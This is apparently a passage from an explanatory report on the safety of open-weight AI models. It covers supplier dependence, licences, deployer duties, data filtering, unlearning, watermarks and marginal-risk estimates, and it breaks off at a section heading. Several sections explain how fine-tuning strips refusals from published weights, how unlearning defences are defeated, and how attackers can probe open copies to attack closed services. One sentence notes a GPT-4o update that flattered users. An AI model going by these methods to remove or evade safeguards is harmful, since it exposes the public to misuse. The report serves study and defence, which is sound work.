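Cursor's customers can also choose closed models from other companies, so Cursor depends on suppliers that sell competing programming tools. The Decoder argues that Cursor therefore needed its own model, because Anthropic and OpenAI offer cheap flat-rate plans that Cursor struggles to match while paying for their models. Cursor's Composer 2.5 costs users $0.50 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $2.50 per million of output, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

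The danger of depending on a competitor became clear in August 2026. SpaceX had just completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor (Shah and Kalia, 2026, for Reuters). OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to cancel and proposed to end access on 12 November.

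In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It alleged that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also said it would supply no future models to Cursor in the meantime.

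OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that makes its GPT-6 models available in Grok Build, the name SpaceX had given Cursor two days earlier. The agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

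Moonshot could not have made the same threat effectively, because a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.5 keeps working no matter who owns Cursor. If Fireworks ended its contract, another host could load the same weights. Cursor did depend on Moonshot for future versions, but a company that loses access to future versions has time to look for another base, while one that loses a closed model has to replace it by the cutoff date.

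The power to withdraw a model can also serve safety. OpenAI obtained new restrictions from SpaceX because SpaceX wanted to keep its access to OpenAI's model, whereas a developer that has already published its weights has much less to bargain with. But this dispute is weak evidence that the power makes AI safer. OpenAI and SpaceX are competitors whose leaders have been in court against each other, and restrictions on outputs may be meant as much to stop SpaceX from training a rival model on them as to prevent harm.

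### What the licences require

A licence is the main formal link between an open developer and a company it has never dealt with. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. Moonshot added a condition for large users to the MIT licence, and Z.ai wrote a new licence for GLM-5.3.

| | Apache 2.0 | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | Use, change and sell for any purpose | Use, change and sell for any purpose | Run, deploy, fine-tune and make derivative models |
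| Added condition | None | Display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in the product | Pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use |
| Who must meet it | No one | Companies whose products have over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Hosting businesses with over $10 billion in revenue in any twelve months, including affiliates |

Apache 2.0 gives users a permanent, irrevocable copyright licence. It also gives them rights to the developer's relevant patents, but a user who files a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent loses those patent rights. Anyone who passes the files on must include the licence and mark the files they changed, but none of the licence's terms limit what the model may be used for.

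Moonshot's condition is about credit. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes the original version from Kimi K2 and calls the licence "janky". The condition also covers derivative works, so further training does not remove it. Like many software licences, Moonshot's provides the model "as is" and disclaims liability for damages. If a customer sued over insecure code written by a model built on Kimi, the application company would have little chance of passing the claim on to Moonshot.

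Only GLM-5.3's added condition, which requires a review, concerns safety. According to noze, it applies to businesses that let others run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. Certain end-user products are excluded, so a large retailer could probably build GLM-5.3 into a shopping assistant without a review.

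The threshold depends on the host's size, not on how dangerous its customers are. Amazon and Microsoft earn far more than $10 billion a year, but Cloudflare, which IntuitionLabs lists as a host of GLM-5.3, earns far less. Someone planning a cyberattack could therefore use a smaller host that Z.ai has not reviewed, or run the weights privately. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash under the plain MIT licence, which has no such condition. The review may improve security at the largest hosts, which serve the most customers, but it can do little to stop a determined attacker.

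To enforce a licence, a developer must discover the breach, identify the company and persuade it or a court to act. Large companies usually comply because they have assets to lose, lawyers who read licences and customers who ask questions, but an anonymous user has little to fear. Many countries also haven't settled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program, not a human author, produces them. If it doesn't, a developer might have to rely on a contract, which generally binds only those who accepted its terms.

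Cursor's case illustrates how much enforcing the display condition depends on discovery and on what the model's developer wants. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion, so it very likely earned more than $20 million a month, yet it launched Composer 2 without naming Kimi. The public might not have learned of Kimi's role if one curious programmer hadn't discovered it. Moonshot publicly backed Cursor's account instead of accusing it of a breach, and their commercial agreement may have replaced the display condition.

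### The deploying company's safety duties

The supplier of a closed model can run safeguards around it for all its customers. In Cursor's own tests, for example, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five Terminal-Bench tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex, which Cursor counted as failures. A company that runs an open model itself must add any such filter itself. If another company hosts the model, the host can run some of the safeguards, but the two companies need to agree on who runs which, or each may assume that the other is checking.

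A filter is usually a smaller model that examines requests, answers or both, and blocks those it considers harmful. Harmful requests are rare, which makes filtering hard. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others will stop 90 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. The company will hear from annoyed customers far more often than from victims of the ten harmful requests that got through, which gives it a commercial reason to loosen the filter.

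Monitoring can catch some of what a filter misses. Fifty questions about a network from one account may reveal an attack even if each question looks innocent. The application company has to keep records, look for such patterns and close accounts, while protecting the privacy of ordinary customers. The original developer cannot do any of this if it never sees the traffic.

A fine-tuned model needs new safety tests, even if the fine-tuning was not about safety, because training on new tasks can change how a model responds to harmful requests. Microsoft publishes safety leaderboards that compare models by attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. A company can use these leaderboards to choose a base model, but that model's score does not carry over to fine-tuned versions.

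The company therefore has to run the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, and enough of them to detect a real change. With 200 prompts, an increase from 4% to 7% is only six more harmful answers, which could easily be chance. Microsoft warns that no single open benchmark covers the full range of model safety.

The main text of Cursor's technical report on Composer 2 describes tests of ambiguous requests, instruction-following, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions, but none of harmful use. Cursor restricted internet access in the training environments to limit effects on the outside world, and it watched for unexpected behaviour during training. It may also have tested for misuse without publishing the results, but a customer cannot tell from the report whether Composer 2 refuses harmful requests as often as Kimi K2.5 did.

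Several tools make retesting easier. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator scores a model's answers automatically and can use another model as the judge, which saves time but adds the judge's mistakes. *Responsible AI Bench* (2026), from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, covers 79 models and eight guardrails, or filters, and includes harmful prompts specific to Singapore that a general test could easily miss.

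Nvidia's Model Risk Bench, released on 1 December, combines definitions of risks, tests for them, and post-training aimed at the weaknesses the tests find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). A company could test its fine-tuned model, train it further on the problems and test it again. Microsoft helped write the risk definitions, and other contributors include Cisco, Scale AI, Reflection and Hugging Face.

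The suite is available on GitHub, so a company can run it on a private derivative that no public leaderboard will include. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which uses the suite's risk definitions, tests legitimate requests along with harmful ones. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score if it were tested only on harmful requests. A company that trains against the suite also needs tests that it has kept out of training.

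Adopting fixes can be the most expensive duty. If Moonshot discovered a serious weakness in Kimi K2.5 and published corrected weights, a company running the original could replace the files and repeat its tests. Cursor would have to repair Composer separately or redo months of training on the corrected base, because Composer's weights differ from Kimi's throughout. Cursor would at least hear about the problem, because Moonshot knows it is a user. Moonshot has no list of everyone who downloaded the weights, so it can only announce a fix publicly and hope that other users notice.

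## Which safeguards survive once the weights are public?

Most of a developer's controls over a closed model work only because every request passes through computers that the developer or its partners run. Once the weights are public, requests can bypass those computers.

| Control | Closed model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them for every user | The developer can publish a filter too, but anyone running the model can leave it out |
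| Monitoring | The developer sees the traffic on its service | Each host sees its own traffic, and nobody sees private use |
| Account bans | The developer closes the account | A banned user can switch hosts or run a private copy |
| Patches | The developer replaces the model for everyone | Each operator decides whether to install the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer ends the service | Hosting platforms can delete the files, but existing copies keep working |

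In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because users had their own copies of the weights. They were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two releases.

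A developer that withholds its weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once it has. This asymmetry is a large part of the case for staged release. It also means that any safeguard in published weights has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The developer can still study abuse on its own hosted service and look for unsafe derivatives on public sites, as Tse and colleagues suggest, and infer from them what private users may be doing. Publishing a filter also helps operators who want to use one. Customers can sometimes override a closed model's safeguards too, through the developer's own fine-tuning service, but the developer can then close the account or the service.

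Most people who misuse an open model won't need to alter it themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to run. If the work costs $5,000 and 10,000 people download the altered model, that is 50 cents per user. The strength of a safeguard therefore depends on how much effort the most capable person willing to remove it and share the result would need. The largest models still need expensive servers, which limits who can run even a version with the safeguards already removed.

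### Refusals that further training removes

Refusal training stays in the published weights. It makes refusals more likely but leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place. Anyone with the weights can reverse this change by training the model further.

According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that further training brought gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general abilities. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), even versions that OpenAI had deliberately trained for harm stayed below its "High" danger level, but that finding concerns the model's abilities, not its safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands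 of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

A company can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A likely reason is that such datasets contain few refusals, so nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse as its weights change.

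### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so some researchers have tried to prevent the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about sensitive biology.

They designed a filter with two steps. First, a program searches every document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, then estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted material. The team trained it on nearly 200,000 labelled examples so that it could tell sensitive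 research from ordinary biology. Because most documents never reach the classifier, it used only about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The team used fairly blunt filters, preferring to remove too much rather than miss something. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, both of the main filtered models relied on the word search alone, which discarded 8.4% of the documents. They differed only in the final 50 billion tokens, where one model's filter also used the classifier and so kept about half of the flagged documents.

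The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models scored at chance level on the separate ratings. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models with the best post-training defences in the comparison. The team saw no loss in common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

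Filtering held up far better than the other defences when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the post-training defences.

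In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The team's attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text may be the real obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker could spend much less because he wouldn't need the test questions. But text with dangerous details would be harder to obtain than the fairly harmless stand-in.

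A filtered model can also use dangerous text included in a request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary of a scientific paper, and the filtered models did well when the request included the summary. They might still be worse at finding the right paper than models trained on the subject, as non-experts usually are, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. A person who already has the paper may gain little from a model that merely repeats it. This limitation of filtering matters most for models that can search large collections of text and combine what they find.

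### Filtering smaller pieces of text

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article, even if only one clause is a problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. In one of their examples, an article about growing vegetables without soil briefly mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. Their filter can hide those words and keep the rest.

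They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One version of the method kept the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train it to predict them. The other replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

Comparing a filtered model with unfiltered ones showed how much medicine it had learned. If the filtered model was trained with computing power C and predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with C′, the slowdown was C/C′. For the largest model, filtering documents gave a slowdown of about 30. Replacing tokens gave one of more than 7,000, meaning that the model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Performance on biology, the neighbouring field that the filtering was meant to preserve, fell slightly.

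These experiments show that document filtering does not always have the tenfold advantage over post-training methods that *Deep Ignorance* reported. To bring the largest model's medical ability back to normal, Rathi and Radford needed only 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after an unlearning method, compared with 13 times as much after token removal. O'Brien and colleagues may have found a larger advantage for document filtering because their word search removed text more aggressively, or because medicine is a much broader subject than weapons-related biology. The two teams also compared filtering with different post-training methods, which may explain some of the difference.

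Rathi and Radford found that token removal made refusals easier to teach, even though filtering could leave a model less able to recognise the subject it should refuse to discuss. After the same refusal training, the models trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. All the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

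### Does filtering work on larger models?

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, a much larger model. It reused the filters for weapons-related content that it had built for GPT-4o and cut the text from several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities that was trained without this cut. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the biology text had no substantial effect.

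Casper and colleagues treat this as a case of ineffective filtering, but it does not closely test what O'Brien and colleagues did. Halving the number of papers about a virus still leaves some in the training data, and most important facts appear in more than one paper. The comparison is also of little use for judging the GPT-4o filters, because the cut in biology data was the only clear difference between the two models, and they may have differed in other ways too. It is good evidence that reducing the data on a subject is not enough, but only weak evidence about the effect of removing the subject entirely. Wallace and colleagues interpret the result more hopefully, suggesting that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on the missing biology text.

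Some developers still do little to filter specific dangers out of their training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit or similar content from the Beam model's training text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Beam's other main safeguard is post-training. Its developers trained one model for capability and another for safety, then trained Beam to combine the behaviour of both. Someone with the weights could probably weaken that safeguard through further training, as they can with ordinary refusal training.

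As of late 2026, the best evidence for filtering still comes from small models. GLM-5.3, with 744 billion parameters, is more than 100 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance* and about 400 times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest model. Tse and colleagues recommend filtering as one of the most durable defences, but the durability studies they cite are from 2025. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release.

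It isn't clear whether filtering would work better or worse for larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering suppressed medical knowledge more strongly as models grew, but larger models also needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover it. A very capable model might learn from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses, or work out a dangerous fact from harmless ones. Small experiments cannot settle this, and a developer may have to complete an expensive training run before discovering that its filter failed.

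### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning starts with a trained model and tries to make selected knowledge unusable. It is much cheaper than training a new model on filtered data. RMU, the method that Rathi and Radford used for comparison, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In simplified form, it minimises

‖h(x_f) − u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

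Here h(x) stands for the activations of the model being trained and h₀(x) for those of the original. The first term pushes the activations for text to forget, x_f, towards a random vector u. The second keeps the activations for other text, x_r, close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two. If the training works, the model processes a passage about cooking as before, but its activations for a passage about a dangerous virus become noise.

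Circuit breaking, one of the defences in *Deep Ignorance*, has a similar goal but doesn't use a random target. It trains the model until its activations for harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, so the old pattern no longer carries through the network. Another loss term preserves the activations for harmless text.

Both methods change how the model processes the forbidden text today, but neither formula includes what will happen when someone trains the model again. Tamper-resistant training tries to include it. The developer simulates an attack during training, checks whether the attacked model has become harmful, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack is less successful. If θ stands for the weights and a(θ) for the weights after simulated attack a, the goal is roughly to minimise

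E[harm(a(θ))] + λ · loss(θ)

where E is the average over the simulated attacks, the loss measures how badly the model does on ordinary tasks, and λ determines how much that matters. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, works along these lines. Latent adversarial training uses a cheaper simulated attacker, which disturbs the activations instead of retraining the weights.

Developers of such defences have often reported resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the defended models, even the best resisted for only several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since one step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only 625 steps. But the independent tests also found that some defences that resisted one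 kind of attack failed against another, and that those that lasted longer often damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency.

O'Brien and colleagues report that TAR had both problems in earlier tests. They left it out of their comparison partly because training it took a lot of compute and was delicate. A defender can simulate only some attacks during training, each of which requires more compute, and an attacker can look for one the defender left out. The same caution applies to the filtering results, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the attacks on their own models. They have published the models, though, so others can try to break them.

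Unlearning seems to hide knowledge more often than remove it. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods. Unrelated examples could not have brought the knowledge back if it had been removed.

Unlearning may still be useful when combined with filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous text included in a request, which filtering alone did not. Models with both defences also resisted several attacks better than models with only one. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with dangerous text in the request. As another defence, the team trained models on false facts about dangerous biology, but this often increased their scores on the test, perhaps because even false text made them more familiar with the subject.

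More ambitious designs are at an earlier stage. Some researchers train a model to concentrate a dangerous skill in a separate part that the developer can withhold at release, but they have shown this only at small scale. Others encrypt the model so that it runs only with the developer's cooperation, which means it would not really be open-weight. Casper and colleagues report that the encryption methods they reviewed can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

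### Why hacking skill is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for sensitive biology because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents. Filtering has worked less well for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text. The ability to attack computer systems consists largely of ordinary programming knowledge applied to someone else's system, and is neither a list of facts nor a tendency.

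If a program copies a user's text into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length, a long text will overwrite whatever is stored next to that memory. Both programmers fixing the flaw and attackers exploiting it need to understand this. Removing every document that explains the flaw from a model's training data would remove textbooks, bug reports and advice on writing secure software. The model would be a worse programmer, and its own code would probably have more security flaws.

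Models also learn to program by practicing during post-training, which a filter on pretraining text does not affect. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, so a stricter pretraining filter could not have prevented any hacking skill the newer model gained. A developer could leave hacking exercises out of post-training, but a model that learns to find and fix bugs in large programs also learns much of what it needs to exploit them.

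Missing facts are less of an obstacle in hacking too. An AI agent can look up a published flaw, try an attack on a test machine, read the error message and try again within seconds. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to work with living material, and mistakes there are slower, more expensive and harder to diagnose. (Practical laboratory skill is also a reason not to treat a low score on WMDP-Bio as proof that a model is safe.)

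Filtering could still remove collections of malware and ready-made attack code, which might make a model somewhat less useful to beginners. Casper and colleagues list filtering such closely connected skills as an open question. The case against filtering them is based mainly on reasoning about how models learn to program, and a good experiment could change that assessment. For now, a developer worried about cyberattacks has less reason to rely on filtering than one worried about biological weapons.

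### What watermarks and fingerprints can trace

Watermarks and fingerprints can help an investigator work out which model produced a text, or which published model a derivative came from, but they do not prevent misuse.

One common type of text watermark works while the model is writing. Before each token, the software uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into two halves and makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the rule can count the favoured tokens. If a text has T tokens and g of them are favoured, the test statistic is

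z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

In an unmarked text of 200 tokens, about 100 should be favoured. A count of 130 gives a z-score of 4.2, which would very rarely happen by chance. A 40-token message with the same share of favoured tokens has a z-score of only 1.9, too low to conclude confidently that it is marked.

A closed developer can apply this watermark to every answer. Anyone who runs an open model also runs the software that picks the tokens, so they can switch the watermark off. Researchers have therefore tried to build marks into the weights themselves. Some train the model to give a distinctive answer to a secret question, which serves as a fingerprint. Others add a faint pattern to the weights that a special test can detect. A stronger mark is harder to remove but also easier to notice or more likely to affect the model's answers. Fine-tuning or editing the weights can still remove these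 marks, although this takes more effort than switching off the watermark.

An investigator who has a model's weights may be able to trace its origin without a deliberate mark, because fine-tuning usually leaves much of the original model recognisable. Researchers can compare two sets of weights and test statistically whether they were trained independently, and they have used related methods to reconstruct family trees of published models. A hosting platform could use such a test to find derivatives of a model with a known flaw, and a developer could use it to enforce a licence, but neither can examine weights kept on a private server.

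With a fingerprint, Moonshot could have tested Cursor's Composer 2 with its secret question and looked for the distinctive answer, provided the fingerprint had survived Cursor's long additional training. A fingerprint would be much less useful to police investigating a fraudulent email, because they cannot query the model that wrote it. A text watermark, even if it survived, would show only which model wrote the email, such as Kimi K2.5. Everyone who downloads the same weights gets the same watermark, so it cannot identify the person who ran the model.

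## How much danger does a release add?

People who download a model can remove its refusals, but they could also commit fraud or break into computers without it. To judge a release, someone has to estimate how much harm it adds to what would happen anyway. Researchers call this addition the marginal risk:

marginal risk = E[harm if the developer publishes the weights] − E[harm if it does not]

E stands for expected value, which weights each possible harm by its probability. If a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that would do $10 billion in damage from 1% to 1.2%, its marginal risk is $20 million a year, even though the attack will probably never happen.

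*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a six-step framework from computer security to apply this idea to open models. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, the harm they already do, and the existing defences. The analyst then assesses the evidence that open models add to this harm and how easy the added harm is to defend against, and states their own assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six aren't necessarily wrong, but none could show by itself that open models had increased the danger.

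Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two threats and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, and low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools to find flaws long before language models existed, defenders could use the same models, and in early 2024 the team knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. The low estimate assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders, which is much less certain now than it was then.

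### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. Suppose an evaluator gives groups of novices a difficult planning exercise that stands in for a dangerous task, and lets each group use a different tool. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Tool | Share of novices who complete the exercise |
|---|---|
| Web search only | 10% |
| Best closed model, safeguards on | 15% |
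| Best open model already published | 28% |
| New open model | 30% |
| Best closed model, safeguards off | 40% |

The new model adds 20 percentage points over web search, 15 over the closed model as customers get it, 2 over the best existing open model, and none over a closed model whose safeguards an attacker has defeated.

A developer deciding whether to publish this model should normally use the 28%, because people who couldn't get it would turn to the best available alternative. If many attackers can get around the closed model's safeguards, the right baseline is higher. The comparison with web search measures how much danger all the models so far have added together, which a government needs to know when considering rules for open models in general. The comparison with a closed model helps a developer choose between publishing the weights and selling hosted access, but only if it includes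 an honest estimate of how often hosted safeguards fail.

Companies don't always make clear which comparison they mean. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists several more, including human performance and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent on this point. Readers therefore learn little from an announcement that a model "adds little risk" unless the developer names the baseline.

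Baselines also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Both studies date from early 2024 or before, so they are poor evidence about 2026 models.

An open model could add risk even if it were weaker than every closed model on the market, so a comparison of abilities can miss some of the added harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. They can experiment on their own copy without anyone watching, then try the successful attacks on the closed service.

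### Ten small increases

Suppose the expected harm from AI misuse is 10 units a year and each new open model adds 0.5. The first release raises the total by 5%, and each later one raises it by a smaller percentage because the total has grown. After ten releases the total is 15 units, 50% more than at the start, although each increase looked small.

A limit set as a percentage of the current total would not prevent this. If each release may add up to 5%, ten releases can raise the total from 10 units to 10 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 16.3 units.

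The problem comes from updating the baseline as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* contrasts a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, with a "pre-AI" baseline, which stays fixed, for example at the technology of 2023. In the example, the tenth release adds 0.5 units measured against the moving baseline, but the total has risen by 5 units measured against the fixed one. A developer could report both numbers. Bengio and colleagues also warn that increases that each look acceptable can compound, and Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI advise open-weight developers to consider absolute risk for the same reason.

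Developers can reply that the baseline would have risen anyway. If one company withholds a model and another publishes an equivalent four months later, the first company has prevented only four months of added harm, or about 0.17 units. This is a good reason not to blame a single developer for the whole rise from 10 to 15, but a much weaker defence of the rise itself, since all ten developers could truthfully say the same and the total would still reach 15.

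The reply also relies on a forecast about competitors, and a company that wants to publish has an interest in making that forecast. The company's own behaviour also affects what competitors do. GovAI found that some companies' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. If several companies have such policies, one company's release can justify the next, so part of the "inevitable" rise happens because everybody expects it.

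A forum post called *marginal risk is bs* rejects this approach as an excuse. It compares an AI developer to a biology laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of other careless laboratories would not make this one acceptable. The analogy is only partly right, because two such laboratories roughly double the danger, whereas a criminal who can already download one model gains little from a second that does the same things. The analogy fits better when a new model has new abilities, or is cheap enough to reach many new users.

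All of this assumes that defences stay the same. If security improvements removed 0.5 units for every release, the total would remain at 10. The case for publishing open models depends largely on whether they help bring about such improvements.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had to make this kind of estimate before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about how harmful it could become if others modified it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore attacked the model themselves. They assumed an adversary with expert staff and a computing budget of several million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss at length but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

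The team used OpenAI's own training methods to make versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and others that were as good as possible at either biology or hacking. The biology version learned from expert material and practised with a web browser. The hacking version practised on puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI did not publish any of these versions.

The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team ran the biology tests on a version of o3 without refusals, to simulate an attacker who had bypassed them, and on three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

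On the four internal biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. Human experts were still better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

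The hacking results were much less worrying. Extra training improved the score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to complete a chain of steps, every model, including o3, failed every time unless it got hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals made no difference. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

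Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles given 367 attempts at each. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of software can make hundreds of attempts, but that many attempts on somebody else's live network would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights.

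The tests probably overstate the gap between gpt-oss and the other open models, because only gpt-oss received the extra training. The fairest comparison was between gpt-oss as released, without a browser, and the other models as released. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The tests may also understate what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, since the training sets were fairly small and the software around the model was simple. Some margins of error were several points wide, as large as many of the differences between models. The conclusion that the release added a small risk in August 2025 still seems reasonable, mainly because similar models were already public.

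### Why the same argument is harder to make now

The hacking results are out of date. GLM-5.3 completed some of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's test. That test differs from OpenAI's, so the scores can't be compared directly, but a model that completes some long attacks poses a different kind of risk from one that completes none.

GLM-5.3 is also a real example of the baseline problem. It surely adds a great deal of hacking ability compared with gpt-oss, but it adds less compared with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download.

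In 2025, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was generally weaker in biology than a closed model rated below High, but it was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models that year with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction.

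If the estimates of a lag of a few months are right, the best open models of late 2026 have passed those closed models in general ability. This doesn't prove they are as capable in dangerous biology. But biological ability followed general ability quite closely in OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, so the newer open models are unlikely to be far behind in this field.

A developer who repeated OpenAI's test on a leading open model today could therefore probably not rely on the comparison with a safe closed model. The developer could argue only that other open models are just as capable, and that argument can justify each of ten releases in turn. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

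Better tests may not solve this. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." If testers fail to get harmful help from a model, they may just not have found the right method. If they miss a danger in a closed model, the developer can correct the mistake later.

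### Four classes of actor

Whether a model is dangerous also depends on who uses it. Tse and colleagues distinguish four classes of people who might misuse published weights.

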